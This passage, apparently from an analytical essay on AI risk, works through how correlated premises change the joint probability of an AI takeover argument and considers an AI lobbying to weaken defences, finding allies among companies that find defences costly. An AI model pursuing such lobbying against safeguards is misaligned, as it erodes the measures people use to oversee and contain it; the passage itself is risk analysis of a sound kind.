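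If these effects outweighed the improvement in defences, the fourth premise's probability would rise with capability. Suppose it was 0.3 at low capability and 0.7 at high capability, the reverse of the original figures. Its marginal probability would fall from 0.58 to 0.42, but the joint probability of all four premises would rise from 0.047 to 0.108. Treating the constraint as independent would give 0.065, underestimating the joint probability instead of overestimating it as with the original figures.

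In the persuasion experiments, larger models changed people's minds only slightly more than smaller ones did, which is some evidence against so large an effect. But lobbying against defences takes less influence than the persuasion premise requires, because defences cost money and slow companies down, so an AI that argued against them would often have allies who already agreed. It would gain less by lobbying against defences already in place, such as software with proven security properties, than against those a government had to keep paying for.
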